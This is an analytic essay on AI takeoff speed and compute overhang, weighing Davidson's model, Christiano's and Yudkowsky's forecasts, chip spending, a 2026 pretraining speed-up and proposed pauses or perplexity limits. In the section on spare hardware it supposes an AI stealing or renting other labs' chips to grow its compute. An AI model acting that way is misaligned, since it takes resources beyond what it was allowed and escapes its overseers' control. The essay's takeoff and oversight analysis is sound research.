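Davidson's model contains a version of Christiano's argument. In a simpler calculation that leaves out research done by AI, effective compute in the largest training run first grows about fivefold a year, because developers keep taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. When they can't raise that share further, growth falls to about two and a half times a year. Davidson found that takeoffs of under a year came mostly from cases in which the distance was short and the largest run still used a small share of the chips,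 or in which AI was already doing much of the research. Using up idle hardware early rules out the first kind of case, but AI research could still produce a takeoff that fast.

His results don't cover an unknown method, since he assumed that AGI would come from improving and enlarging existing ones. His timeline is also outdated. He expected investors to recognize AI's importance around 2034, and Alexander, reviewing the report on his blog Astral Codex Ten later in 2023, already thought that was much too late.

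Astral Codex Ten quotes Davidson's calculation of how freed hardware could speed up the software loop. Suppose a developer trains AGI with 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP of effective compute over four months. It then uses a tenth of that capacity for software research, and each AGI needs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. That is enough to run about 100 million AGI researchers. Davidson estimated that doubling the quality of AI software took 40,000 researcher-years at the time, and he assumed it would take a hundred times as many by the arrival of AGI. Dividing that requirement by the number of AGI researchers gives a doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson's own figure was about a month.

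The division assumes that 100 million researchers achieve 100 million times as much as one. But they also need compute for experiments, and it comes from the same chips that they run on. Economists have a standard formula for production with two inputs that can only partly replace each other. If *L* is the amount of thinking, *K* is the compute for experiments, and both start at 1 with equal weight, then research output is

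*Y* = (½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>.

The more negative *ρ* is, the more the scarcer input limits output. Davidson used −0.5 in his own model, where it described how much the tasks AI can't do slow down the rest. With that value here and *K* held fixed, a hundred times as much thinking multiplies output by only 3.3, and no amount of thinking can multiply it by more than 4. That limit depends heavily on the weights, and rises to 100 if thinking counts for 90% instead of half.

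Better software also lets many experiments run on less compute, which raises *K* without new chips. Alexander tried different settings in Davidson's model and found it hard to stop the explosion with bottlenecks or crowding among researchers, unless he chose values that seemed out of line with ordinary economics. He added that 100 million disembodied researchers would be so unusual that ordinary economics might be a poor guide.

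Byrnes doubts that experience with LLMs is much of a guide to the next method. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argued that the long series of efficiency gains in LLMs comes from their dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like AGI wouldn't share. Its developers could run their experiments with little compute, so a shortage of chips would hardly slow them down. A shortage does slow work on LLMs, and it does so more when firms are already using their chips. A developer with many idle chips could run all the experiments its new AI researchers asked for, whereas one with no spare chips would have to take them from customers, from the next training run or from the researchers themselves.

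## What firms have done with compute since 2018, and what a pause would change

### The gap in 2020

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Two months later the researcher Andy Jones argued that AI might already be in an overhang. He estimated that the compute for training GPT-3 cost about $5 million and guessed that staff cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so any of them could have paid for a model a hundred times as expensive. Jones thought GPT-3 would prompt such projects within months.

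Chips would have been harder to find than money. Jones estimated that GPT-3 used about 1% of what Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, sold to data centres in a quarter. A model a hundred times as large would have needed a whole quarter's sales, and several firms trying this at once could have run out of chips to buy.

Jones also saw that competition might discourage spending. A trained model has no protection like a patent, so if many firms build one, they may compete away the profits. A firm that foresees this has less reason to risk $1 billion. He doubted this would matter much while so much human work remained to be automated, and the spending since then supports his view.

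But the giant projects didn't come within months. Nine months later, Jones called his post "pretty 'shrill'" and said that convincing the people with the budgets was much harder than he had thought. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that training it took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

So for almost three years, some of the richest firms in the world put off most of a scale-up they could afford. One commenter on Jones's post thought Google's labs didn't believe larger models would keep improving, which is one of the frictions Christiano had worried about. The firms may have been right to wait. Nobody knows whether a $1 billion model would have earned back its cost in 2021, before ChatGPT's release showed how many people wanted one. When developers did close the gap, they scaled up a little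 over fourfold a year, which is fast but far from a sudden jump.

### Half a billion dollars for one model

The compute used in the largest training runs has continued to grow about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Compute also got cheaper, so the cost of the largest training run rose only about a hundredfold, to roughly $490 million.

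Budgets grew more slowly than that. Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together spent about $295 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. In early 2026, their forecasts for the year totalled about $500 billion (about $200 billion for Amazon, $175–185 billion for Alphabet and $115–135 billion for Meta).

These figures give a very rough stand-in for the overhang ratio. In 2020 each of Jones's three firms was spending about 4,000 times the cost of GPT-3's training compute on buildings and equipment each year. In 2025 Alphabet spent about $91 billion, less than 200 times the cost of training Grok 4. The remaining gap is smaller than it looks, because the cost of a training run covers only the months it uses the chips, while the developer has to pay for the whole cluster first. xAI's cluster cost several billion dollars.

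Labs can move some compute from other uses to a large training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $2 billion of it to serve users and $5 billion for research and development. Most of the research money paid for experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. A lab like this could make its next run several times larger by stopping experiments and turning customers away, but it would lose revenue and the results it needs to design the run well.

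The world as a whole has less spare hardware for AI than it used to. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory-chip capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). If AI firms bought the other half too, they would only double their supply. Any single lab has a much smaller share, so an AI that could steal or rent other labs' chips could still increase its compute a lot.

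### Christiano's forecasts five years later

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in September 2021, Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. He expected this to reach something like trillions, mostly in the hope of future profit, by the time things got "crazy". He gave no date, so the forecast can't yet be proved wrong. Three firms plan to spend $500 billion in a year, far more than $10 billion, though a good part of that hardware serves customers and isn't for research. Yudkowsky said that spending in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he thought regulation would stop AI from earning that much. Spending hasn't reached the trillions, but it has come close enough to make his doubt look weaker than it did.

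Spending has also risen steadily, with nothing close to the tenfold leap that Christiano said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast spending about 70% more in 2026 than in 2025.

He also expected huge increases in chip manufacturing, with firms "bidding up prices of inputs crazily". Memory prices have been bid up in this way. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% because data centres are competing with phone makers for the same memory chips. Rising prices are some of the best evidence for Christiano's general picture, since buyers don't bid up prices when there is plenty of unused supply.

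Christiano's forecast about Nvidia went badly. He believed Nvidia was selling its AI chips for ten times what they cost to make, and that rivals such as Google would compete this markup away. He offered to bet that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures its chips. He admitted that over the previous year Nvidia's shares had risen by 70%, while the semiconductor shares he had bought instead had risen by 50%. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen roughly eightfold since the debate and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 65% in its 2022 financial year to about 75% in its 2025 financial year, which means it was charging about four times what its products cost to make.

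This mistake matters for the hardware argument because competition worked much better among the buyers of chips than among the sellers. Firms rushed to buy compute, as Christiano expected, but high prices meant each dollar bought less. If Nvidia's rivals catch up, the same budgets will buy more compute, though only as fast as factories can make the chips.

Christiano's main test for a slow takeoff, a doubling of world output within four years, has not been met. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so it would take more than 23 years to double. He also thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and that hasn't happened either. Neither forecast has failed, because the fast takeoff that would refute them hasn't happened. But if AGI arrived next year and transformed the economy at once, it wouldn't be a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense,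 despite the trillions of dollars in data centres.

### The speed-up of 2026

A lab can keep every chip busy and still improve abruptly, and OpenAI may have done so this year. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's own record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The measure is the average surprise per token,

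*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | earlier text),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers call *L* the loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e<sup>*L*</sup> if the logarithm is natural, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as somebody choosing among four equally likely tokens.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's private code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the model and its training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

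A steady supply of new chips is unlikely to make log-perplexity fall seven times as fast. Suppose log-perplexity falls by the same amount each time compute doubles. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, a fall seven times as fast would require it to grow 4<sup>7</sup>-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year, which is impossible. But if pretraining had almost stalled, with compute growing only 1.5-fold a year even when better methods are counted as extra compute, the faster pace would require growth of 1.5<sup>7</sup>, or about 17-fold, a year. A firm could manage that for a short time if it had unused methods and hardware.

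gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, thinks that this is more or less what happened. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together, and went on to use up a "compute overhang" in a few larger runs. The timing fits, since the next big model came five or six months later and the largest runs usually take three or four. gw offers this only as the explanation to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

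If this account is right, it is a problem for Christiano's argument. OpenAI had money and strong rivals, and its chips were presumably busy with customers, experiments and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Yet it couldn't use more compute to improve pretraining until it had solved some technical problems, and then two years of progress came out within months. On the other hand, that progress was spread over months and several models, and it didn't suddenly transform the world.

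Better methods probably account for a good part of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of each year's public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year, while the compute in the largest runs grew about fourfold a year.

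Those experiments stopped at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3 used, and some methods bring large gains only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% on a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. With methods like this, the contributions of hardware and software are hard to separate, because a firm needs a large cluster to get the benefit or even discover it.

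Pretraining loss also fails to reflect many gains in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, found that the best score rose by 14 points a year once reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Labs had been spending comparatively little on this kind of training, so they could increase it quickly at first. This was a small overhang in a crowded, well-funded field, and labs began to use it as soon as they knew the method worked.

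### Why a pause might build up an overhang

Christiano's argument depends on firms being free to scale up, which a pause would prevent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this reasoning to argue for moving quickly, writing in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that shorter timelines were more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

Suppose that a pause freezes the size of the largest training run for three years while the compute that a project could buy grows by 40% a year. The overhang ratio rises by a factor of 1.4<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.7. If researchers also keep finding methods that cut the compute needed to a third each year, the largest run after the pause could have about 74 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Research, which the pause does not restrict, contributes a factor of 27 to that increase and so accounts for most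 of the danger in this example.

The main reply is that chips improve because firms like Nvidia and TSMC invest in them. These firms invest because they expect to sell, and AI developers are now among their biggest customers. If a pause cut the growth of available compute from 40% a year to 10%, compute would grow by only about a third in three years. This reply is much stronger now that AI takes half of the world's memory than it was when gamers bought most graphics chips. But it depends on the kind of pause. Under a ban on large training runs, people could still use existing models, and firms would keep buying chips to run them.

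A pause also doesn't put AI ahead of where it would otherwise have been. In the example, developers who never paused would have used the extra chips and methods as they came, and would have reached the same point by the third year or earlier. The pause makes the final jump larger, but it also keeps the largest models from advancing for three years. Altman's side can answer that a year of safety research on almost-AGI systems is worth more than a year of research on today's models. That may be true, but then the case for speed depends on what researchers would do with each year, and the overhang alone isn't enough to support it.

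AI Impacts looked for other technologies in which progress paused and then jumped to catch up, and found no clear example. This is some reassurance that a pause in AI wouldn't lead to such a jump, but AI depends unusually heavily on general-purpose computing hardware, which other industries also pay to improve.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject Altman's argument completely in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Besides the objections about thresholds and freed hardware, they say that exposing people to ever smarter AIs as fast as possible is no way to learn how to make them safe, since nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its makers want. They also call Altman's reasoning an excuse, and say his rush to build far more computing hardware showed it was hollow. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking as much as $7 trillion for chip production. Altman's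 pursuit of more chips doesn't refute the argument, but anyone who believes that scarce chips keep takeoff slow has a reason to want fewer chip factories. Even if new chips are all put to use immediately, they would still be there to run copies of an AGI later.

The proposals now under discussion are narrower than a full pause. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but warned that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic expects labs under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the time to find better pretraining methods. They would then have new methods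 ready when the limit rose, though they couldn't be sure about the ones that only work at full scale.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, ability at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as the best score overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Firms would still have a profitable use for their chips, so less hardware would pile up than under a full pause, but the world would also gain less time.

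In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover support a limit of this kind but prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They worry, among other things, that a developer could cheat by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would do badly on a test of predicting ordinary text.
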